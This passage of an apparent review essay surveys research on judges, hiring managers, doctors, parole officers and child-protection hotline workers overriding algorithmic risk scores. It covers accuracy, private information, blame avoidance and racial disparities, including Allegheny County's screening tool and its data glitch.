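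An organisation could apply this by including some known errors when it trains people to use a model, but they could become too suspicious of a system that is usually right. The task also gave students readings that settled the matter, so the only downside of extra checking was a little lost time. With essays, a reader who becomes more suspicious of the model may replace its errors with their own.

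Jovchevski and colleagues propose designing systems that prompt users to question their outputs. One design, the reflection machine, presents users with questions about why the system might have reached its answer, whether other interpretations exist and what it may have overlooked. Another adds "defeaters", explicit signals that an output may be unreliable. In the loan officer's case, a defeater could flag any applicant whose income pattern was rare in the system's data. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that compulsory reflection would not suit decisions made in seconds, and that it could become a routine that people click through. The failure of Skitka's "Verify" prompt suggests that this second problem is serious.

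Schlicker and colleagues would also shift some of the work of checking a system from individuals to organizations. A hospital or developer can track results over thousands of cases and across different groups of patients, so it is better placed to notice that a system has deteriorated than a doctor treating one patient at a time. Similarly, a university can check whether many admissions readers have started to disagree with a model in the same direction since its last update, which a reader who sees one essay at a time can't do.

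## Records of people overruling algorithms in courts, hiring and medicine

In most of the experiments on wrong advice, the researchers knew the right answer and chose how often the aid would fail. Judges, recruiters and doctors overrule real algorithms without knowing the right answer, and their decisions often prevent anyone from learning what would have happened otherwise. Economists have still estimated the effects of these overrides. They found that overrides usually made decisions worse on the outcomes they measured, though a minority of people did better than the algorithm they overruled.

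### Bail judges compared with a risk score

The most detailed evidence comes from bail courts in the United States, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 of these decisions, made by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The version published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025 has the same main findings.

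For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention only for people with the highest score for new arrests, about 16% of cases. Judges could overrule it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained, overruling it in 18% of all cases.

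A direct comparison of misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges. ("Misconduct" here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends.) Suppose that an algorithm set to release the safest 70 of 100 defendants would see seven of them commit misconduct, and that the same algorithm set to release 90 would see 18. A judge who releases 90 and sees 18 commit misconduct has a rate of 20%, double the algorithm's 10% at its stricter setting. But this judge has picked out risky defendants exactly as well as the algorithm, and simply accepts more risk in order to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

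effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive number means that the judge's disagreements with the algorithm raised misconduct, and a negative number means that they lowered it.

The algorithm would have released some people whom judges detained, so working out its rate runs into the selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues deal with this by using the court's rota. Among people arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determines which judge hears the case, so the judges receive similar mixes of defendants. The estimate then takes four steps:

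1. Take all the defendants at or below some risk score, whom an algorithm with that cut-off would release.
2. For each judge, plot the share of these defendants the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Fit a line through the judges' points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if everyone in the group went free.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

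Many judges released nearly everyone with low scores, so the line does not have to extend far beyond the data. Without the rota, the researchers could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

The method relies on the line remaining accurate beyond the range of the judges' data. As a check, the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour among the remaining defendants. At least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

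It also assumes that the judges were trying to achieve what the researchers measured. That is more plausible than usual here, because the city's bail judges may legally consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge might still worry more about violence than about missed hearings, or be more lenient with defendants who have jobs or children. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. When they divided defendants by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of the judges did worse than the algorithm within every group. These checks make other goals an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, although a judge who was lenient for reasons unrelated to these categories would still look unskilled.

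On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that nearly 70% did no better than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, meaning a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

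These are percentages of judges, not of overrides, so a judge whose overrides do harm on balance may still have been right about many defendants. The percentages are also imprecise. The estimate of nearly 70% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all the judges. The researchers caution that the results for individual judges are generally too noisy to show reliably how well each one performed. Still, the differences between judges were not just luck. Those who did badly against the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after an adjustment for noise.

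### What the more accurate judges may have known

To investigate why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. They classed judges as "low-skill" if they had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and everyone else as "high-skill", so the high-skill group was larger than the 10% who beat the algorithm. Compared with the algorithm, misconduct averaged 1.5 points lower for the high-skill group and 3.5 points higher for the low-skill group.

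An auditor with only the defendants' records and the judges' decisions would have struggled to tell the two groups of judges apart. Like the invented advisers Ana and Ben, both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

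Both groups of judges used the recorded facts in much the same way, so the researchers infer that the groups differed in how they used private information, which the algorithm lacked. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts available to the algorithm, then estimated what would have happened if the judges had followed their usual patterns. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, so their departures from habit seem to have been useful, while the low-skill judges did worse than the model of theirs.

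Judges in this court usually decide from the written report before the hearing, so the researchers could examine much of the private information directly. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult or people whose reports listed "aggravating factors," such as a perceived threat to the community, although these facts did predict misconduct.

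Events unrelated to the defendant also affected some judges' decisions. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' rate did not change significantly. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

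The researchers also asked the judges how much weight they gave to 19 factors when deciding whether to require money bail, and 28 judges replied. High-skill and low-skill judges reported giving similar weight to facts the algorithm used, such as a history of missing court. High-skill judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while low-skill judges said they put more on demographic facts, mainly race. With so few respondents, these differences are barely distinguishable from chance, and people don't always know what influences their decisions.

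Private information is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the high-skill judges' advantage. When the researchers added the contents of the reports to their model, it still explained almost none of that advantage, so they have not identified the facts these judges used well. These judges were also more likely to order treatment for drug or alcohol problems, supervision, or no contact with a victim. If such conditions keep people out of trouble, some of these judges may have reduced defendants' risk rather than predicted it better.

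Noise cannot fully explain the low-skill judges' results, although Angelova and colleagues describe these judges as adding noise and inconsistency. A judge who decided at random would do as well as the random rule, and one who added noise to a partly accurate judgement would fall between that rule and the algorithm. To do worse than random, a judge has to make a consistent mistake, such as treating a harmless fact as a warning sign. Unless the estimates for detained defendants are wrong, some of these judges therefore had a statistical bias.

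### Other comparisons in bail courts

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared judges' decisions with those of a model that the judges did not have. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, the study assessed decisions mainly by whether released defendants came back to court. It also relied on the near-random assignment of defendants to strict and lenient judges, and tried a range of assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. In simulations, the model could reduce failures by up to 24.7% at the same rate of jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures, while also reducing racial disparities.

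Stricter judges in that study jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A model trained only to imitate the judges outperformed them, even though it had none of their private information. This suggests that whatever else influenced them did more harm than good on average. The law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest, even if they thought a serious charge was reason enough for detention.

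Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what the judges wanted. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan concluded that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum from a different court, so it does not contradict the 90% figure, but it shows how much such estimates depend on what researchers assume about judges' goals. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases where judges made systematic mistakes was clearly an improvement, but whether it should replace all their decisions depended on how one weighed misconduct against jailing.

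Some algorithms do worse than judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool, in which judges received its recommendations for some defendants but not others. The recommendations alone produced more errors than judges did without them, and the tool seemed to recommend cash bail too often. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but seeing them did not significantly change the judges' error rates. Judges would probably have made more mistakes if they had always followed the tool, so disagreeing with it is poor evidence of bias.

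### Hiring managers and doctors

*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could overrule the test's recommendations, and according to Angelova and colleagues' summary, those who did so more often ended up with worse hires, judged mainly by how long the new employees stayed. If most exceptions had reflected useful private information, the managers who made more of them should have done better. But managers may also want someone who works quickly or gets on with colleagues, and an employee who does both may still leave after six months. The finding is therefore good evidence that the exceptions did not help companies keep staff, but weaker evidence that they were mistakes in every respect.

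In medicine, the standard is often a guideline. Jason Abaluck and colleagues studied guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Blood thinners reduce that risk but can cause serious bleeding. The researchers counted a departure from the guideline as justified if it matched measurable differences in how much patients benefit from treatment. Most departures did not, and many physicians' decisions were no better than random. A patient's records may leave out a reason for caution, such as frequent falls or, as with Dr Parker's patient, fear of another bleed. Unrecorded information and patients' wishes could therefore explain some departures, but it would be surprising if they explained most.

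Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that physicians and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines. Physicians have a strong incentive to choose well for themselves and their families, and they usually know a lot about the patient. Angelova and colleagues suggest that greater expertise or knowledge may explain the difference. However, Finkelstein and colleagues compared how closely people followed the guidelines, so their study does not show whether departing from them improved anyone's health. Physicians could also be overconfident about their own treatment.

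In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer used an algorithm to predict which emergency patients were having a heart attack. They compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test and with what later happened to the patients. Doctors tested many low-risk patients who did not benefit, and many high-risk patients they did not test later suffered serious harm or died. If doctors had usually had good medical reasons to think the untested patients were safe, those patients should have done better than the algorithm predicted. But some may have been too frail for treatment or refused a test, and a later death would not show that the doctor was wrong not to test them. To address such objections, the researchers also compared shifts on which doctors tested more patients with shifts on which they tested fewer, and the results again suggested that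 doctors had made errors.

### Following a recommendation for cover

These studies mostly treat an override as a disagreement about the case. But the survey of Canadian judges and lawyers suggested that people may also follow a recommendation to protect themselves. Albright (2025) tested this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* by separating the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it.

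Kentucky had a checklist that scored each defendant's risk from 0 to 24, and court staff could tell the judge whether the score was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores (below 14). It made no recommendation about high scores, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge who already knew a defendant's risk level therefore learned nothing about the defendant from the recommendation. If recommendations work only by giving judges information, the decisions of judges who already knew the risk level should not have changed.

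Before the law required judges to consider risk levels, they set no money bail for about 31% of defendants with low or moderate scores. That share then rose by 15 points relative to the trend among high-risk defendants. Some of the rise might have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels before the law, but Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, the recommendation itself still made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants just below the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points, from 66%, for people accused of a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, whom a judge could easily recognise as low-risk without an algorithm.

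Albright's explanation begins with which mistakes other people can see. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may blame the judge. If a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody finds out. In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

cost of detention ÷ cost of a visible mistake < chance of misconduct ÷ chance of detention

The costs are those the judge expects to bear. The chance of misconduct is for a defendant released without money bail, and the chance of detention is for one who has to pay it. A lenient recommendation lowers the cost of a visible mistake, because the judge can point to the recommendation. This raises the left-hand side and leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so fewer cases meet the condition for money bail. As Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the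 legislature".

The results are strong evidence that recommendations influence judges through more than the information they provide. They are consistent with judges wanting protection from blame, but Albright did not measure fear of blame, and some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect a law.

The same incentive can favour detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A judge may therefore override an algorithm less often before an election than after it without having learned anything about the defendants. Albright points out that fear of criticism might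 also explain why some judges became harsher after hearing about a violent crime committed by someone other than the defendant.

Kentucky's judges did not always follow the algorithm's recommendation, even though it gave them cover. They could override it by giving a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk". The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, when full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. The Intercept (2020) describes research by Megan Stevenson that found more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

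### Racial differences in overrides

A policy meant to treat people alike can widen racial gaps if judges follow its recommendations more often for some defendants than for others. The Intercept reports that Albright's 2019 study of the Kentucky law found judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. The lenient recommendation increased release without money bail by about 17 percentage points for white defendants and 9 for Black defendants.

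Most of this gap came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges treating Black defendants more harshly. Judges who saw many Black defendants responded less to the recommendation than judges who saw mostly white ones. Within each judge's own cases, the gap was about three quarters smaller and no longer statistically clear. The state-wide figures therefore cannot show that a particular judge's override was racially biased, but they do show a serious problem with the policy, since a Black defendant could benefit less from it than a white defendant with the same score, whatever the judge's motives.

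A study of sentencing in Virginia gives more reason to suspect individual judgements. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges' departures from a risk tool's advice were linked to longer sentences for Black defendants, while departures linked to age, marital status and employment were lenient, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount. Sentencing judges may legitimately consider more than risk, which could explain leniency towards someone with a job. It does not so easily explain the racial difference, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think bias against an out-group may be responsible. Inconsistency also appears in recent work by the Data Collaborative for Justice, which found that New York City judges neither follow assessment recommendations nor behave consistently across races, according to Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*

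### Parole officers in Georgia

Newer research on parole is more favourable to overrides. In Georgia, an algorithm scores people leaving prison from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision, but parole officers can override it. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined 8,352 people whose scores were close to a cut-off between levels. Powell works for the state agency that supervises them. Officers overrode the algorithm to choose stricter supervision for 1,254 people and lighter supervision for 941.

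Stricter overrides were associated with a three-year rearrest rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. Lighter overrides made no significant difference to the rate, so officers may have saved resources with little loss of safety.

An override here changes how closely an officer watches someone, and closer supervision may itself prevent crime. If so, the officers might have done just as well by choosing people at random for extra supervision, without knowing anything the algorithm did not. But if supervision helped everybody equally, lighter supervision should have led to more arrests, and it did not. Perhaps the officers were good at identifying who needed close attention and who didn't.

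The parolees whom officers treated more strictly also differed from the rest. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers picked riskier people, so the true benefit should be larger than the estimate. This is plausible for violence, since the group had more previous violent arrests. However, they were also slightly older and had fewer arrests for drug and property offences, which could mean a lower risk of a new arrest of any kind. The researchers say that officers were assigned to parolees at random, but their main analysis compares parolees who received overrides with those who did not, and officers did not make overrides at random.

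White people made up 43% of parolees whose officers followed the algorithm, but only 35% of those who received stricter supervision. Other facts about the cases may explain the difference, but if officers were quicker to impose close supervision on Black parolees for no good reason, their overrides could have been unfair even if they reduced crime overall.

### A poor record and a charge of bias

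Much of the evidence from courts and hiring supports the claim that overrides are usually worse than the algorithm's recommendations. But that is a claim about averages, and it doesn't show that a particular override was biased, which depends on the reason for it.

A judge's average is a poor guide to whether a particular override will turn out well. Angelova and colleagues' figures imply that about 29% of the defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice went on to commit misconduct, compared with about 14% of those whom the algorithm and the judge agreed to release. The algorithm had correctly identified a riskier group, but about seven in ten of its members still had no recorded misconduct. Many overrides by a judge with a poor record will therefore look right afterwards, and some by a very good judge will look wrong.

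Even a clearly mistaken override may not be biased. A judge might detain someone because of an unrelated crime in the news, which is noise if such news affects cases haphazardly. A judge who always distrusts out-of-state addresses has a statistical bias. A judge who treats non-white defendants more harshly than white defendants who pose the same risk shows unfair bias. A judge who detains someone to avoid criticism before an election may have judged the risk correctly and acted out of self-interest. These causes need different remedies, and a court could not learn which one it needed by counting overrides.

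The evidence can still justify limiting discretion, even if no one is accused of bias. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better following the algorithm, but Angelova and colleagues warn that a single rule for all judges would lose what the best ones add. They suggest giving judges regular feedback on the people they released, and having the algorithm use the facts that skilled judges rely on.

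## A child-protection hotline studied from several sides

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be neglected, hotline workers decide whether to send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016, they have had a computer-generated risk score to help them. Researchers have compared the workers' decisions with the score, with decisions from before the score existed, and with what later happened to the children. One team concluded that the workers had reduced the algorithm's racial disparities, while another concluded that the algorithm had reduced racial disparities in the workers' decisions.

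### How the score reaches a decision

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every allegation of child abuse, so hotline workers have discretion only over other reports, most of which allege neglect. A call screener questions the caller, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends either investigating the report ("screening it in") or closing it. A supervisor makes the final decision.

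The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain that the county's records hold hundreds of facts about the people in a report, including their criminal history, use of public services and earlier contact with child protection. A worker can hardly weigh all of these systematically for each call, so the tool used two predictive models to condense them. Looking two years ahead, the models estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again if the county closed the report, and the chance that the child would enter foster care if the county investigated. The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

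A foster-care score of 18 or more also triggered a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite the name, a supervisor could close the report, but had to document why. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that 29.3% of children in discretionary reports scored high enough for a flag. Supervisors closed the reports on 21.0% of these high-scoring children.

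This arrangement made disagreeing with the tool harder than agreeing, but only when it flagged a family for investigation. A supervisor who investigated a flagged family had nothing to justify. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that the county later added a default recommendation to close the lowest-risk reports, which workers could overrule without a supervisor's approval. Screeners' feedback was also lopsided, as it is for bail judges. They normally learned what happened to a family only in the rare cases where a child died or nearly died.

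Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They found that organisational pressure, workers' knowledge of the case and their opinion of the tool all influenced how far workers relied on the score.

The county has since changed the tool. In November 2018 it dropped the model that predicted new reports, stopped using public assistance data and began using birth records. A third version followed in July 2019. The county appears to still use the tool, because a paper by Rittenhouse and colleagues, accepted by a journal in May 2026, describes it in the present tense and calls the third version the most recent. Most research on workers' decisions concerns the original version.

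### Decisions made with a wrong score

Many of the tool's scores were wrong for well over a year. Some of its database queries returned zero instead of the true figure, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues date the end of this glitch to December 2017, while *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) dates it to February 2019. Screeners did not know about the glitch at the time.

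Once the county had found the fault, researchers could compare the score a worker had seen with a corrected one. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova did this for 10,946 reports in a later paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The scores matched in only 2,458 reports. The displayed score was too low in 5,836 and too high in 2,652. Most errors were small, and some arose because the county's records had changed since the call. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the glitch affected only a small fraction of reports. That is hard to reconcile with these counts unless most of the mismatches came from changes in the records.

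The flags were less reliable than the scores. By the corrected figures, 2,849 reports should have displayed a flag, but 1,958 of them, more than two-thirds, did not. Only 41 reports displayed a flag by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers treated reports with the same displayed score differently depending on the corrected score, which they would not have done if they had simply followed the screen. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, workers sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Investigators, who never see the score, then arranged services for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% of those in the second. Workers sent reports that deserved a flag to investigation at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

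Workers could do this because they had heard the call and could open the same records that the tool had misread. In effect, the glitch left them with recorded facts that the tool lacked. They also had experience reading these records without a score. The tool displayed only its result, not the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that displaying those facts might have exposed the zeros, or persuaded workers that they did not need to open the original file.

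The glitch did not affect reports at random, because it mostly hid the histories of families who had them. The reports with understated scores also seem to have been riskier than other reports with the same corrected score. The results are still good evidence that workers made few omission errors, since they investigated these families despite seeing low scores.

Workers were less successful when the score was too high. Except among the very highest scores, they investigated these reports about as often as correctly scored ones with the same displayed score. They did overrule wrong flags somewhat more often than flags in general, investigating 57% of wrongly flagged cases and 66% of all flagged cases.

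Wrong flags may have done more harm than that comparison suggests. Fogliato and colleagues compared wrongly flagged reports with similar unflagged reports. The odds of an investigation were about two and a half times as high with the wrong flag, and the resulting investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This looks like a commission error, because the workers had access to the correct records. But with only 41 reports, the results did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance. A flag also made a report harder to close, so any effect may come from the approval rule rather than from trust in the tool.

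Senior screeners' decisions matched the scores less closely than those of screeners hired later. Cheng and Chouldechova defined senior screeners as those who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 afterwards. Senior screeners also sent more families for investigation, even when the score and other recorded facts were the same. But there was no evidence that they compensated better for the glitch, and newer colleagues seem to have avoided the tool's errors about as well.

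### Two comparisons of racial disparities

Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but about half of the reports to the hotline involve a Black child. Workers decide which reports to investigate but cannot change who gets reported. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated a larger share of the reports about Black children.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues asked what would have happened between August 2016 and May 2018 if the algorithm had decided alone, investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. It would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the tool actually investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of nine points. The researchers chose a cut-off of 15 because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers ordered, but it also produced the second-largest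 gap of all the cut-offs tested. The workers' gap was smaller than the algorithm's at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

The workers got this result by disagreeing with the algorithm in both directions, about more than a third of children of each race. They declined to investigate 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children, although the algorithm would have selected them for investigation. They investigated another 13.1% of Black children and, judging by the study's totals, about 19.5% of white children, although the algorithm would have passed them over.

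Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterward, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among the reports with the highest scores, it shrank by 6.0 points, about 65% of the earlier gap in that group. The researchers conclude that the tool reduced the role of human bias, especially through the default to investigate high-risk reports.

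An invented example shows how both conclusions can be true. Suppose a hotline receives reports about 100 Black and 100 white children. An algorithm gives high scores to 60 of the Black children and 40 of the white children, and if it alone determined the decisions, only those 100 children would be investigated. Before the workers can see the scores, they investigate 80% of the high-scoring Black children, 65% of the high-scoring white children, and a quarter of the children with lower scores in each group. Once they can see the scores, they investigate 80% of the high-scoring white children too, and change nothing else.

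| Who decides (invented figures) | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 58 | 41 | 17 |
| Workers using the tool | 58 | 47 | 11 |
| Algorithm alone | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The gap was 17 before the tool was introduced and 11 once workers used it, compared with 20 for the algorithm alone. Showing workers the algorithm's scores narrowed their gap because it drew their attention to white children they had been overlooking. The workers kept their gap below the algorithm's by investigating some low-scoring families, more of whom were white.

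The real figures follow this pattern in part:

| Study and period | Gap before the tool (points) | Gap with the tool (points) | Gap for the algorithm alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 2015–2018 | 11.3 | 9 | 20 |
| Fogliato and colleagues, 2015–2017 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, 2010–2019 | 10.9 | about 7.6 | not estimated |

The comparison with workers alone helps a county decide whether to adopt a tool, and the comparison with the tool alone helps a county that already has one decide whether workers should be free to overrule it. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the second comparison "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the algorithm to decide by itself. But some critics feared that the county might one day let it do so to save money, and the comparison is also relevant to any rule that makes overriding the algorithm harder.

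The choice of comparison can change whether the workers appear biased for or against Black families. If the admissions manager from the earlier sections moved to the hotline and treated the score as neutral, he or she would conclude that the workers favoured Black families, because they investigated Black children about nine percentage points less often than the algorithm would have and white children about two points more often. Someone who thought both groups should be investigated equally often would conclude from the same decisions that the workers were biased against Black families, because they investigated 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children. Neither conclusion is justified without knowing how much danger the children were in.

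### Whether the tool caused the change

The evidence that workers had a smaller gap than the algorithm is fairly consistent. It is less certain whether the tool reduced the workers' gap, because the county introduced it for every discretionary report at once, leaving no similar reports for comparison. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that the gap fell slightly after the tool was introduced, but doubted that they could attribute this to the tool, since other policies and the mix of reports may have changed at the same time. Fogliato and colleagues found no overall change. Their estimate for reports that deserved a flag suggested a smaller gap, as Rittenhouse and colleagues' did, but it was too imprecise to count as a finding.

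Rittenhouse and colleagues have more data and better checks. The gap showed no consistent trend before 2016, and the change was largest among the reports the tool was most likely to affect. They also examined how often children were removed from home within three months of a report, using abuse allegations as a comparison group because the county investigates all of these with or without a score. The racial gap in removals fell by 1.7 points, about half its earlier size, but this result met only a weak standard of statistical significance. The overall gap in investigations fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened again, while the reduction among the highest-risk reports lasted.

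Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the change to the default that sends high-risk reports to investigation. But during the first 17 months, most of the reports that should have had a flag did not display one, and workers investigated these about as often as the reports that did. Many of the reports with a missing flag still displayed a fairly high score, which may have been enough to influence the workers. The researchers use recalculated scores throughout to avoid misclassifying reports, but these scores do not show which message was on the screen when a worker decided.

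The researchers' ties to the county and the tool also matter. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects, as their paper discloses. They also have interests in a data consulting company. Rittenhouse did not build the tool. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, depended on the county for data and access but did their analysis independently. Chouldechova, who co-wrote both studies of the glitch, had earlier described the tool's development in a paper with Vaithianathan. Independent researchers should repeat the before-and-after analysis, particularly because the builders' own paper favours the tool, although these ties do not make anybody's figures wrong.

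### What the workers were trying to predict

If children in one group are in more danger, investigating both groups equally often would leave some of them unprotected, so a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore estimated the gap between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which they measured by whether a child left at home entered foster care within six months. The selective labels problem arises here too, so the estimates are ranges. The gap was between 8.8 and 10.4 points before the tool and between 6.2 and 7.2 points afterwards.

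This is stronger evidence of human bias than disagreement with the score, because it compares workers' decisions with what happened to the children. But foster care is a proxy for danger, and officials and courts decide who enters it. If they remove Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, the measure will make both the workers and the algorithm look fairer than they are.

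The share of reports that workers closed but that were followed by a removal within six months also fell, from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. Among the highest-risk reports, though, more investigations ended without a removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that catching more severe cases justified this increase. That is plausible, especially if some of those families received help at home, but it depends on how much harm a needless investigation does, which they did not measure.

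By the tool's own standard, the algorithm was more accurate than the workers. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or became the subject of another report within two months, and a closed report as correct if neither happened. The algorithm alone would have been right 51.0% of the time, and the workers using it were right 46.5% of the time. Part of this comparison is unreliable because an investigation can lead directly to a removal, so the decision affects the outcome, as it does with hospital admissions.

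The workers also had a different goal, which was mostly to judge whether a child was safe now. They asked callers whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether anyone in the home used drugs. In interviews, they said that a new report might come from a feuding ex-partner, and that a child might enter foster care after a conflict with a parent that involved no abuse. A worker who looks for immediate danger may be poor at predicting foster care two years later and still be good at the job. No study has yet compared the workers and the tool by the workers' own standard.

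The researchers watched caseworkers disagree with the tool in several cases. In one, a family with a long record scored 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in an investigation. In another, the tool recommended closing a report alleging that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The caseworker thought the allegation serious, found a similar one in the file and decided to investigate. A third family scored only 11, but the caller alleged drug use and neglect, and the file showed recent truancy. Some of the children were young, and some had serious dental problems. The caseworker recommended an investigation because of the combination, and said one or two of these facts alone would not have been enough.

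Many workers also thought that the tool overestimated the risk for families who used public services and underestimated it for those who could pay for private ones, which don't appear in the county's records. The county disputes part of this, saying that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. The workers could still be right if other records common among poorer families, such as those of public mental health treatment, raised the score.

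This belief may explain how workers reduced the racial gap without trying to. Black families in the county have more recorded contact with public agencies, so discounting such records would lower the workers' estimates of risk for Black children more often. Seven of the 13 workers said they did not decide on the basis of race. Five caseworkers said they considered whether racial prejudice had affected who got reported or what the caller said. One thought race was the reason a dentist had failed to report a white boy who needed nine root canals.

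These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place in 2021, at least three years after the decisions the statistics cover. The researchers had also shown the workers those statistics before asking about fairness, which may have encouraged flattering accounts of how the gap had narrowed. The three cases show that workers had relevant information that the score lacked or underweighted, but not how often such information led to a better decision.

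### Child-protection scores in other counties

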